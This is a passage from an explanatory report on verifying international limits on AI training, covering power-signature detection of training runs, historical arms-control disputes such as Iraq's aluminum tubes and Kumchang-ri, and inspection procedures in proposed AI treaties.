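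Unfinished halls can look complete. In one image in Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville*, the first building has fans and the second seems to be in the final phase of construction, but Epoch put the site's computing power at zero.

Secrecy is also weak evidence of a breach. Companies and local officials often negotiate ordinary data center deals under nondisclosure agreements, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's with all the secret data center agreements?* (2026). If 60 percent of lawful projects and all unlawful ones were secret, learning that a project is secret would raise a 5 percent suspicion of a breach to about 8 percent.

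### "Beijing Military City"

Secret military sites that an agreement allows are probably the hardest to clear of suspicion. In early 2025 the *Financial Times* published satellite images of a 1,500-acre construction site about 30 kilometers southwest of Beijing, which showed at least 100 cranes, according to Asia Times. Military experts told the *Financial Times* that they expected fortified bunkers for China's leaders, and intelligence analysts had reportedly nicknamed the place "Beijing Military City". Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher at a think tank in Taipei, thought it looked more like an administrative complex or a large training base.

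In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggested a third possibility, that the site may hide a secret program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about the human level. Webster argued that the site has plenty of room, signs of underground construction, and a military purpose that would explain heavy security. A nearby lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. Training also works better on one huge campus than on several distant ones, because the chips have to keep exchanging data.

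These points are all about whether the site would suit a secret AI program. They would be equally true if it were only a command center, so they are almost no evidence that the program exists. Webster's comparison with Meta's planned campus in Louisiana is also misleading. The 92 acres given for that campus match its announced floor space of about 4 million square feet, but the campus covers much more land.

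Webster acknowledged that a "preliminary, non-specialist review" had found no public sign of large AI computing facilities there, but added that China would try to hide evidence of a secret program.

Some of the evidence would be difficult to hide. A large underground data center still needs a large electricity supply, so analysts could look for new substations and power lines. It also has to release its heat. If a one-gigawatt data center released all its heat into a lake of one square kilometer with an average depth of 5 meters, the water would at first warm by about 4 degrees Celsius a day, which should show up in infrared images. A 100-megawatt data center would warm the same lake by 0.4 degrees a day, which the weather might mask.

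Seismic instruments can detect underground work, but *How to Catch a GPU* classes such specialized sensing as a way to confirm suspicions about known sites, not to find unknown ones. Near Beijing, it would probably confirm only that somebody was digging, which would also be true if the site were a bunker. China could refute the AI theory by letting foreigners in, but it has good reasons to keep them out of a command center even if the basement contains no AI program. For now, the idea that the site houses an AI program is speculation.

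### Why training has a rhythm

If outsiders can measure a site's electricity use many times a minute, they may learn something about the work inside. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on different parts of the same batch of data. Each calculates how the model's parameters should change, then they combine their results and start the next batch together. The chips draw close to full power while calculating and less while exchanging data and waiting for the slowest one.

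*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) takes the details of this cycle from earlier work by Ko and Zhu on power grids. The cycle repeats about once a second. Calculation takes up 55 to 80 percent of it, and power drops by roughly 30 percent during the rest. The power draw of a run that peaked at 100 megawatts would fall by about 30 megawatts and rise again every second or so. Data center and grid operators already treat these swings as an engineering problem.

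Inference has no shared cycle like this. Requests arrive at different times and vary in length, and the software adds and removes them at every step. Power use fluctuates, perhaps by more than in training, but usually without a steady rhythm.

### Measuring one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether power use can identify the work a real chip is doing. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, of which 510 were of training and 170 of inference, using 17 openly available language models. The other 250 were of 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip.

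They then trained a classifier to detect whether the chip was doing AI work and, if so, whether it was training or inference. It was right 97 percent of the time on models that were not in its training data. The most recognizable part of training was the update to the model's parameters, when the chip draws less power because memory speed limits the step.

The 97 percent figure does not show how often the classifier would raise false alarms at a lawful site. More than half of the recordings were of training, whereas most recordings from a lawful site would be of something else. When the three types of work are weighted equally, the figure falls to 95.5 percent, which suggests that the classifier did worse on the less common types. Inference was the least common, and mistaking it for training would cause a false alarm. Every training recording also included at least one complete parameter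 update, so the classifier never had to recognize training from only part of an update.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports an experiment on one H200 with a different kind of detector. Instead of learning what training looks like, this one learned only what the permitted work looks like and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 short episodes of training that the experimenter had placed among permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. (At that rate, 100,000 lawful chips with a probe on each would raise about 11,000 alarms an hour.)

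The detector depended heavily on the recordings of permitted work. When those recordings left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm 99.97 percent of the time the chip sat idle, although nobody had cheated. In an equally ordinary mistake, the experimenter used idle recordings to set the alarm threshold but not to teach the detector what was normal. The threshold rose so high that the monitor never went off and missed all 188 episodes. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* recommends running some known training to check that the alarm works. The monitor with the raised threshold flagged only 0.17 percent of such training.

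All this requires physical access to the chips. A foreign government is more likely to get permission to put a meter on the cable that supplies a whole building or a row of racks.

### Measuring a whole building

Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector for that kind of meter and tested it on simulated data centers. The main difficulty is that the rhythm of training drifts. One overheating chip or congested cable can slow the whole run for hours, so a test that looks for a single fixed frequency cannot follow it.

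Their method cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame it calculates how strong the power fluctuations are at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for the path through the frames that stays on the strongest frequencies without jumping around too much, and gives it a score:

score = (sum of log contrasts − total steps between frequencies) / number of frames

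The score uses the natural logarithm of contrast, which is the strength of the fluctuations at the chosen frequency divided by the median for that frame. Training scores high because one strong, slowly moving frequency runs through all the frames. Inference scores lower because even the best path has to jump between random peaks. The alarm threshold was about 0.91, so a perfectly steady rhythm would have to be about 2.5 times as strong as the median to trigger an alarm.

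The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute window, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent without drift, but only 23 percent with moderate drift. An operator who knows about the meter can try to disguise training, but the disguises that worked best in these tests required much more computation to produce an equally good model.

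The meter can be fairly simple, but it needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second mostly cancels out a rhythm that repeats once a second, and it cut detection to 32 percent. The hourly or quarter-hourly readings on an electricity bill are therefore too infrequent to show this rhythm.

A rate of 1 percent per window would still produce false alarms at a lawful site on most days. For longer monitoring, Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows in a running score. The score starts at 1, each window multiplies it by

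1 / (2 × √p)

and the alarm goes off above 1,000. Here p is the share of lawful windows that look at least as much like training as the observed one. A window with p = 0.25 leaves the score unchanged, a less suspicious one lowers it, and one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. They compared each window with 5,000 simulated lawful ones, so the most suspicious result possible multiplies the score by about 35. Two such windows would set off the alarm after ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days of lawful operation, it went off three times.

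### Other loads with the same rhythm

The detector finds regular cycles in power use, and training isn't the only thing that produces them. Kimpson and colleagues name several lawful causes:

- a non-AI program that repeats a similar cycle of heavy and light work
- requests that reach an inference service at regular intervals
- a large batch of inference jobs, such as an evaluation of a new model, that many chips process in step
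- a group of servers that only reads users' prompts, when demand is constantly high
- the power controls in the hardware itself

On a single Nvidia A100 chip, the power controls made power use rise and fall 0.31 to 0.45 times per second whenever the workload varied. The researchers expect this to matter less at a large site, because the controls on different chips wouldn't be synchronized. They suggest keeping a list for each facility of frequencies known to have innocent causes, as physicists do when they search for gravitational waves. Making the list would require access to the hardware, and a real training run at a listed frequency might go unnoticed.

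Lawful training also complicates detection, because most proposed limits allow small training runs and fine-tuning, which have their own rhythms of power use. The simulated lawful data centers included eight such jobs, but together they had only a tenth of the peak power. A rhythm in the meter readings isn't enough to distinguish one large forbidden run from several permitted ones.

### Tests that nobody has done

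The 96 percent figure comes entirely from simulations. The model of training power has some basis in published measurements, but Ko and Zhu could compare it only loosely with real facilities because companies keep their data private. The model of inference is weaker because Kimpson and colleagues built it from descriptions of how the software works and have not checked it against measured power use. That weakness matters a great deal for false alarms, since the threshold depends on how inference behaves.

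Experiments on single chips can't replace recordings from a large cluster. A single chip doesn't have to wait for thousands of others, and on one A100 the rhythm changed a power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. Researchers need to record a large cluster with a meter outside the building and measurements on the chips at the same time, during training, inference and the innocent cycles listed above. Kimpson and colleagues have planned such a study but do not yet have the equipment. It should run for weeks, because errors with a lasting cause, such as a nightly job, could make false alarms cluster in a way that the simulations don't include.

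The tests should also cover more than one country's equipment. American analysts once overestimated Soviet nuclear yields because they had developed their formula from explosions in different rock. A detector tuned to American data centers could be similarly biased at Chinese sites with Huawei chips and different software, and taking more readings wouldn't remove the bias. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union reduced such doubts by measuring each other's nuclear explosions. Similarly, each country could let the other put a meter on one data center while it ran a known mixture of jobs.

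### Existence, size and use

| Evidence | That a site exists | Its size | Its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Good for large buildings above ground | Rough, perhaps within a factor of two or three | Very little |
| Infrared images | Supports other evidence | Little | May show that the site is running |
| Electricity records | Weak, because many factories use as much | An upper limit on computation, if the chips are known | Very little |
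| Fast meter on the building | Only for known sites | Good for power, rough for computation | Shows a rhythm that may be training, so far only in simulations |
| Probe on a chip | Only with access | None | Good at telling training from inference, but on only one type of chip |

Even the evidence in the last two rows doesn't establish a breach of a limit on training computation. Suppose a meter detects the rhythm of training for 29 days at a site that draws 100 megawatts. If each chip drew one kilowatt and worked at the speed assumed above, a single run using the whole site would have taken about 10^26 FLOP. If the chips were as efficient as Epoch projects for Omaha in 2028, the run would have taken about 2.3 × 10^26. But if the site was running five separate jobs, each may have been well below the limit. The other government would have good reason to ask for the training records or an inspection,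 but a public accusation would be premature.

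## Who decides whether ambiguous evidence proves a breach?

Under most arms control agreements, each government decides for itself whether another has broken the rules. American officials studied American data on Soviet nuclear yields and the Krasnoyarsk radar and announced their findings, which Soviet officials rejected. No court ruled on either dispute. According to Chayes (2021), this approach worked fairly well for large weapons in fixed places because satellites gave each country an adequate picture of what the other had.

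A government can use everything its satellites and spies collect, including intercepted messages it will never publish. It has to convince its own leaders and legislature, and then its allies, who must often take the secret evidence on trust.

Some agreements give part of the job to an international secretariat, the permanent staff of a body such as the IAEA. Its inspectors can enter buildings, take samples and question engineers. But they rely on governments for tips about where to look, and they report to a council or board of governments, some of which may be friendly with the accused. Chayes notes that relying on such organizations has also raised doubts about their objectivity and competence.

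Independent scientists usually see the least evidence, but they can publish all of it, as Meselson's team did with the bee droppings, so anyone can look for mistakes. They have to convince other scientists, but no government has to act on what they find.

### Tubes for centrifuges or for rockets

Between 2001 and 2003, government analysts, inspectors and outside experts tried to work out why Iraq wanted aluminum tubes. After the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors had dismantled a nuclear weapons program that Iraq had hidden from them, and they left the country at the end of 1998. According to The New York Times, American agencies learned early in 2001 that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes made of a very hard alloy. Jordan seized the first 2,000 or so that summer. *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) gives their dimensions as 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters in diameter, with walls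 3.3 millimeters thick.

The CIA concluded that the tubes were for rotors, the spinning cylinders inside a centrifuge. Iraq would have had to cut each tube to less than half its length and machine the walls down to about a millimeter. Even then, each centrifuge would have done only a quarter or a fifth as much enrichment as a prototype Iraq had built before the Gulf War, and Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make one bomb a year. It would also have needed bearings, casings and end caps in similar numbers, and nobody had seen it buying them.

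The other explanation was that the tubes were for an 81-millimeter artillery rocket, which Iraqi engineers had copied from the Italian Medusa. In the 1980s Iraq had bought 160,000 tubes for this rocket with the same alloy, length, diameter and wall thickness. Inspectors had seen thousands of them.

The commission that President George W. Bush appointed to explain the failure set out each agency's position in WMD Commission's *Case Study*:

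| Who | What the tubes were for | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear weapons program? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Centrifuges | Yes |
| National Security Agency and the imagery agency | Centrifuges | Yes |
| Department of Energy | Rockets | Yes |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Rockets | No compelling evidence |
| IAEA | Rockets | No evidence found |

The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, also backed the CIA, saying the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. But almost every centrifuge specialist who studied the case, in the United States and abroad, disagreed with the CIA, according to Albright.

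### How the dissent traveled upward

In October 2002 the agencies combined their views in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior officials and Congress. Each agency had one vote, regardless of its expertise in centrifuges. The estimate gave the majority view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and recorded the dissents.

The agencies in the majority agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program but disagreed about the evidence. The CIA would not have reached that conclusion without the aluminum tubes. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes and relied on the remaining evidence, including a report, based on forged documents, that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. If the Energy Department was right about the tubes and the CIA was right that the rest was not enough, the evidence did not support their shared conclusion. An Energy Department analyst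 later admitted that the department had not wanted to say, just before a war, that Iraq wasn't rebuilding.

The CIA told senior officials that the agencies disagreed, but it described the rocket explanation as a probable "cover story". A warning that the agencies knew less about Iraq's program than before the Gulf War came on page 13 of the estimate, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding it. The president's daily briefings gave even less space to doubts, and several reports on one topic could look like confirmation when they all came from the same source.

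Administration officials left out most of the remaining doubt. On September 8, 2002, before the estimate was finished, National Security Advisor Condoleezza Rice said on television that the tubes were "really only suited for nuclear weapons programs". Secretary of State Colin Powell mentioned the disagreement to the Security Council on February 5, 2003, but attributed the rocket explanation to "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves". Houston Wood, a centrifuge expert who had advised Energy Department colleagues, called this a slap in the face. The political scientist Robert Jervis argues in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* that leaders have reason to prefer confident intelligence because they need it to sell their policies.

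### What inspectors and invaders found

Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. According to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council on January 27, 2003, that the tubes were consistent with Iraq's explanation that they were for rockets, and that they would not suit centrifuges without modification. He added that trying to buy them was prohibited anyway. Iraq had therefore broken a rule, although the widely publicized claim that the tubes were for centrifuges was false.

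By March 7 the inspectors had Iraqi design documents, purchase records and committee minutes. A team of centrifuge specialists from the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain had concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. In the IAEA's update that day, ElBaradei still promised further checks, citing the uncertainty in any verification. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

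After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found no evidence that Iraq had a centrifuge program after 1991. The group also examined why Iraq had demanded far more precise tubes than a cheap rocket needs, which was the best remaining argument that the tubes were for centrifuges. A committee had tried to make the rockets more accurate in 2000, partly by making their weights more uniform. The permitted variation in a finished tube's weight fell from 150 grams to 30. An engineer then set one limit twice as tight as necessary to ensure that the tubes would pass military inspection.

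The rocket explanation didn't fully account for the precision Iraq had specified for the tubes. In the last months before the war, Iraq was making rougher tubes itself and accepting them for the same rockets, so it evidently didn't need that precision. The investigators attributed the unnecessary requirement mostly to bureaucracy and fear of an official who punished failure. An outside analyst could hardly have guessed that, and a wasteful purchase made for those reasons can look a lot like a secret program.

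### Why the error lasted

Analysts expected deception because Iraq had deceived them before. In November 1990 they had thought Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb until the late 1990s, and after the war they discovered that it had been much closer. The WMD Commission considered their suspicion reasonable but found that it had become a presumption. CIA nuclear analysts said that only a reliable and very well-placed informant could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. Once they regarded the rocket explanation as a lie, they treated evidence supporting it as a sign of Iraq's skill at deception.

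Expectation cannot fully explain the error, because the Department of Energy also believed Iraq was rebuilding and still identified the tubes correctly. Its experts had compared the tubes with the rocket in detail. The army's rocket analysts did not know the rocket's dimensions, although the Energy Department had circulated them in August 2001. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications, but the agency refused because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges. According to Albright, a CIA analyst briefed the IAEA the following January with a table that compared the tubes with two old centrifuge designs but left out the rocket, which was the only exact match.

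An example with invented numbers shows how much that omission could distort a judgment. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that the tubes are for centrifuges before considering that their dimensions exactly match those of an existing Iraqi rocket. If a centrifuge designer would have a 2 percent chance of choosing those dimensions and a rocket maker a 90 percent chance, the match has a likelihood ratio of 1/45, and the analyst's confidence should fall to about 8 percent. If the designer might have copied the rocket as a disguise, the 2 percent could be as high as 30, but the analyst's confidence should still fall to about 57 percent.

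Secrecy explains less of the CIA's own mistake than one might expect, because skeptics at the Energy Department, the State Department and the IAEA had seen the evidence and argued about it for more than a year. But secrecy did keep the argument from the public and most of Congress while officials spoke freely about the tubes. Government experts told Albright they were afraid to discuss the case. He published their doubts in September 2002, and the press covered them. But he could not name the experts, and an administration official had assured reporters that the best scientists agreed with the CIA.

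Withdrawing the charge would also have been embarrassing. According to Albright, the United States had told China it was prepared to use force to stop the shipment, and CIA officers had been present at the seizure in Jordan. If the cargo was rocket parts, both governments would have wanted an explanation. The potential embarrassment probably prolonged the error but did not cause it, since the CIA had formed its view before the seizure. By March 2005, the agency's analysts had privately accepted the rocket explanation, but it had still not published a reassessment.

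The role of political pressure is disputed. The WMD Commission found no case in which pressure changed an analyst's judgment. But the National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* notes that the government had drafted a public paper on Iraq's weapons by July 2002, months before the estimate it supposedly summarized. Both can be right, because the CIA had made its mistake by 2001, and officials who later wanted a case for war had little reason to look for errors.

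### Governments that prefer not to know

Governments also have reasons to overlook cheating. A leader who has signed a popular agreement, or is negotiating a new one, may not want to hear that the other side is in breach. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* calls this an incentive to "know less" and cites a warning from the 1990s by David Kay, a former chief weapons inspector in Iraq. Kay made the opposite error in September 2002, telling the BBC that the aluminum tubes meant Iraq was "going for a large scale program".

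The American government may have felt the same incentive when it reportedly delayed blacklisting DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. Overlooked breaches are harder to study than false accusations, because a government that decides not to look leaves little evidence. An outside body might help with both problems. It doesn't need to win support for a war, though its staff may want to protect the agreement because their jobs depend on it.

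### What counts as "adequate"

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) summarizes the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's argument that instruments can show how much cheating might go unnoticed, but political actors decide how much of that risk to accept. Officials often promise adequate verification as if instruments could also establish what is adequate. In early 1963, for instance, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven, though no seismologist had calculated either number. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

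The required standard can also change with the politics of the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that many Republican senators in 2010 judged Barack Obama's New START treaty by a markedly different standard from the one they had applied to George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty. According to a summary of Gallagher's book on the test ban talks, the assumptions about verification that dominate American policy have made stable agreements harder to reach.

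Some standards are still better than others, because detection limits, false-alarm rates and the difficulty of evasion can all be measured. The claim that the alloy in Iraq's tubes was too good for rockets was false, since Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries used it in theirs. But no one could tell from the metal what Iraq intended.

Tests are most useful when both sides accept the method beforehand. In January 2003 CIA contractors spun some tubes to see whether they could survive the speeds inside a centrifuge. The first results suggested they could not. The CIA objected to the method, the contractors issued a correction, and the Energy Department rejected the correction. A former senior official said the tests had inflamed the dispute.

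A simple calculation can narrow the argument over whether a ban on AI training runs above 10^26 FLOP is worthwhile. At the speed assumed in the opening section, about 500 groups of 16 chips would have to work together to reach that limit in a year. The ban's value therefore depends on whether a country could hide and connect about 8,000 chips, even if nobody can find a single group of 16. Engineers can estimate how difficult that would be, but deciding how large a chance of failure to accept is a political choice.

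### When companies and spies hold the evidence

Mark Daley, an AI researcher and university official in Canada, thinks this choice will be especially hard in agreements on AI. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any large training run in advance and let monitors follow it. To check a run, monitors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. A rival could use the same information to learn how fast the country can mobilize computing power and how its best laboratory works.

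Fear of spying leads each country to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. Better AI makes this worse in one respect, because it can extract more secrets from the same data, including data that monitors stored years earlier.

Daley doesn't show how strong this cycle would be. In Iraq, inspectors got into every site they asked to visit, and the American government's stated confidence hardly changed. More access doesn't help much if the accuser has stopped revising its view in response to evidence. But Iraq had lost a war and was under Security Council orders, while neither China nor the United States would have to let inspectors in, so their first problem would be access.

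To slow the cycle, he wants monitoring systems to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected country check what left the building. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works against a hostile state. He also wants experts from both sides to test possible ways of cheating early, with agreed assumptions and published ranges of uncertainty, so that opponents can't present every imaginable trick as proof that verification is impossible.

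An AI dispute would probably have fewer neutral experts than the tubes dispute did. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists worked at government laboratories and had no commercial interest in the outcome. Many of the people who can interpret the records of a frontier training run work for the few companies that do them. American companies supplied some of the evidence behind the distillation charges, and they would benefit if their Chinese competitors were punished. Their evidence may be good, but another government has little reason to accept it without checking. Intelligence agencies could add intercepted messages or an informant's account, but they would be even less willing to show that evidence.

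A joint secretariat, like the one in Daley's example, could at least compare company records with chip inventories and ask to visit a site when the two didn't match. It would need engineers from both countries, just as the IAEA's centrifuge team included citizens of an accusing country. Its reports should give each expert group's reasons separately, so that readers can see if experts in the majority agreed for incompatible reasons, and should set the innocent explanation beside the suspicious one. Governments would still decide how to respond to its findings.

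They would also have to decide quickly. Both sides had samples of the tubes to examine, but they still argued about them for about two years before the war. Daley says a finding that arrives after a forbidden model has been trained and copied still provides information, but comes too late to serve as a warning.

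## How can a suspected breach be settled before the agreement collapses?

The United States and the Soviet Union settled several complaints in the 1970s in a private forum, the Standing Consultative Commission. They set it up under the ABM Treaty, and it also dealt with the Interim Agreement of 1972, which froze the number of missile launchers on each side. Delegations met at least twice a year in Geneva, and neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

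The Soviet Union once complained about shelters over American missile silos. From 1973, crews strengthening Minuteman silos worked under prefabricated covers of about 2,700 square feet, which stayed up for between ten days and four weeks. The United States said the covers kept out bad weather. They also blocked the view of Soviet satellites, and the Interim Agreement forbade deliberate concealment that hindered national technical means of verification, such as satellites. According to a State Department account sent to the Senate in 1978, the United States cut the size of the covers by almost half in early 1977, and both sides confirmed that neither should use covers that hindered monitoring. This gave the Soviet Union a better view without requiring the United States to admit a breach.

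The commission also cleared up an American suspicion. In 1973 the United States saw the Soviet Union digging silos of a new design, which would have been a violation if they were for missiles. Soviet delegates said the silos were launch-control posts, and the United States accepted this in 1977 after more talks and intelligence. A third case involved a real breach, which Soviet delegates acknowledged in March 1976: they were late in dismantling 41 old launchers. They promised to finish by June 1 and to start no more sea trials of replacement submarines until then, and they kept both promises.

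In all these cases the accused either had a true explanation or could fix the problem easily. At Krasnoyarsk the Soviet Union could do neither. The United States raised the radar in the commission in 1983, and Soviet delegates falsely said it was for tracking objects in space. The commission could not inspect anything or decide anything without both sides' agreement, so it could not settle the matter when one side lied. Washington published the charge in January 1984. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, complained that American concerns vanished into the commission. That was partly unfair, because in June 1985 the commission still produced an understanding about using air-defense radars during missile defense tests. Its remit did not cover yellow rain or the yields of nuclear tests.

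A commission for AI would have to work much faster. The two governments could spend four years discussing silos because a few more silos would not have been decisive in that time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* quotes a 1985 study's view that such a commission's purpose "must be entirely on the side of preserving agreements". A body with that purpose may accept weak excuses too readily, so it needs a deadline after which an unanswered question goes to someone else.

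### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998, American newspapers reported that intelligence agencies had found thousands of North Koreans digging a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri. Under a 1994 deal called the Agreed Framework, North Korea had frozen its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The agencies suspected the tunnels would house a secret reactor or a plant to extract plutonium. North Korea denied it, and the deal gave the United States no right to inspect the site.

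North Korea offered to let American inspectors in for $300 million. The United States refused to pay for access, but it had good reason to keep talking because Congress was threatening to cut off money for the fuel oil. In March 1999 North Korea agreed to a visit that May and another a year later. The United States promised to support a potato-growing project and supplied 100,000 tons of food for it, in addition to a much larger donation through the United Nations. American officials denied that the food was payment.

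The visitors found a large complex of empty tunnels. The State Department reported in June that the site held no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or unfinished. It was too small and the wrong shape for a reactor like North Korea's existing one, and poorly designed for extracting plutonium, though extensive changes could have made it usable. The site was still empty on the second visit.

North Korea had nine months to remove equipment, so empty rooms alone would have been weak evidence. The dimensions of the tunnels were much better evidence because they would have been hard to change. The charge that the site was for a reactor was almost certainly a false alarm, although North Korea never convincingly explained what the tunnels were for.

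The visit to Kumchang-ri removed a dispute that might have ended the Agreed Framework in 1999, and the food given in exchange fed hungry people. But rewarding access could encourage a government to dig more suspicious tunnels. The deal collapsed after October 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The inspection had cleared only Kumchang-ri, and enrichment could go on in other buildings.

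### A right that nobody has used

A challenge inspection is supposed to make this bargaining unnecessary. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused has no right to refuse. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the demand is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Inspectors then have up to 84 hours at the site. Under an arrangement known as managed access, the host can cover equipment, switch off computer screens and limit how many rooms inspectors enter, though the inspectors choose which ones. If the host keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden part is lawful.

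An inspection is harder to get under the nuclear test ban treaty, because at least 30 of the 51 members of its council have to vote for one. The treaty isn't in force, so nobody could demand an inspection over the alleged Chinese test of 2020.

No government has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the procedure has been available since 1997. A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal some of its intelligence. If inspectors find nothing, the accusing government is embarrassed and may have helped a guilty state that moved its chemicals in time. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. Governments have usually had milder options, such as private talks or, in Syria, a special fact-finding mission.

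In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 proposal from Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari give a different reason, which is that governments don't invoke the procedure against a violator with a great-power patron. That probably explains some cases, but it can't explain why nobody has challenged a country without such a patron. The right may still deter cheating, but after almost thirty years without a challenge, the first one would look extremely hostile.

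### Who can start an inspection, and who can stop it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, has the most detailed dispute procedure of the AI proposals. An accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the accuser isn't satisfied, it can request a challenge inspection by inspectors both countries have approved.

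| Agreement or proposal | What starts an inspection | Who can stop it | Time limit for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A member's demand | Three-quarters of the council | 108 hours after inspectors enter the country |
| Nuclear test ban (not in force) | A member's demand | The council, unless 30 of 51 members approve | Inspectors enter the country within six days of the demand |
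| MIRI draft treaty | A member's request or the council's own analysis | Any council member | 24 hours after the council approves |
| Uppsala proposal | An anomaly in monitoring data, a member's request or a routine schedule | Nobody, if an anomaly triggers it | None given |

MIRI modeled its procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the voting rule. Every council member would have to approve a challenge inspection, and the first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory.

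If an accused country used its vote to block an inspection, the accuser would have few mild options left. The draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes against a country when there is credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence. The council reviews these actions only afterward. A blocked inspection could turn a suspicion about one building into a military crisis. It would be safer to take away the accused country's vote and rely on the draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections per country per year to prevent abuse. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 also gave each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, though only at listed sites.

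Under the Uppsala proposal, no country would have to accuse another to start an inspection. A new international organization would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, and would automatically have the right to inspect if the data showed an anomaly. A country can accept such a visit more easily than an accusation. But someone still has to decide how unusual the data must be to justify an inspection, and a low threshold would produce many unnecessary inspections that no official could call off. Paying the inspectors would also be hard. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

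A new organization would also be unusual for a two-country agreement. In a dataset of 99 inspection and monitoring arrangements from 33 treaties, two-country treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes the same approach in *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario it published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips to licensed data centers and let each other's auditors watch them. Rodriguez and Cox's summary adds that each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified. An inquiry at a licensed site could start as soon as a resident auditor noticed something, with no need to negotiate entry.

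Suspicion of an unlicensed site would be harder to settle. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret program using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. ChinaTalk counts about 2.8 million H100-equivalents under Chinese control, so the remaining 1.5 percent would be about 42,000. An undeclared 200-megawatt site could hold about 200,000, so finding one would show that the 98.5 percent estimate was badly wrong.

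These proposals also differ on who has to prove what. In the MIRI draft, the operator of a declared data center has to provide enough assurance that its chips are doing nothing forbidden, or switch them off. At an undeclared site, which a cheater would be more likely to use, the accuser has to produce credible information before anyone can enter. One way to shift that burden, suggested in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, is to treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, or to presume from it that a more serious breach took place. Treating the refusal as a breach in itself is fairer, because a government may also refuse in order to protect a lawful secret.

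### An undeclared 200-megawatt site

Suppose two countries must declare every AI data center above 10 megawatts and may not do a training run above 10^26 FLOP. One country's satellites find an undeclared site in the other with equipment for about 200 megawatts, and infrared images suggest it is running. About 200,000 chips there could finish a forbidden run in about 14 days, as in the low estimate for Colossus.

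The procedure below combines parts of the existing treaties and proposals. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Deadline | Step | What would clear the site | What would confirm a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Private question | An explanation that outsiders can check, such as ore deliveries to a smelter | An admission that it is an undeclared AI site |
| Day 4 | Records and a temporary power limit | Too little electricity used for a forbidden run | Delivery records for enough AI chips to fill the site |
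| Day 7 | Visit | No AI chips and no sign that anyone removed them | AI chips, or records of a forbidden run |
| Day 14 | Joint report | Both countries' experts accept the innocent explanation | Experts establish which rule the host broke |
| Afterward | Remedy or partial suspension | The host corrects the problem or opens the site | The host refuses access or repeats the breach |

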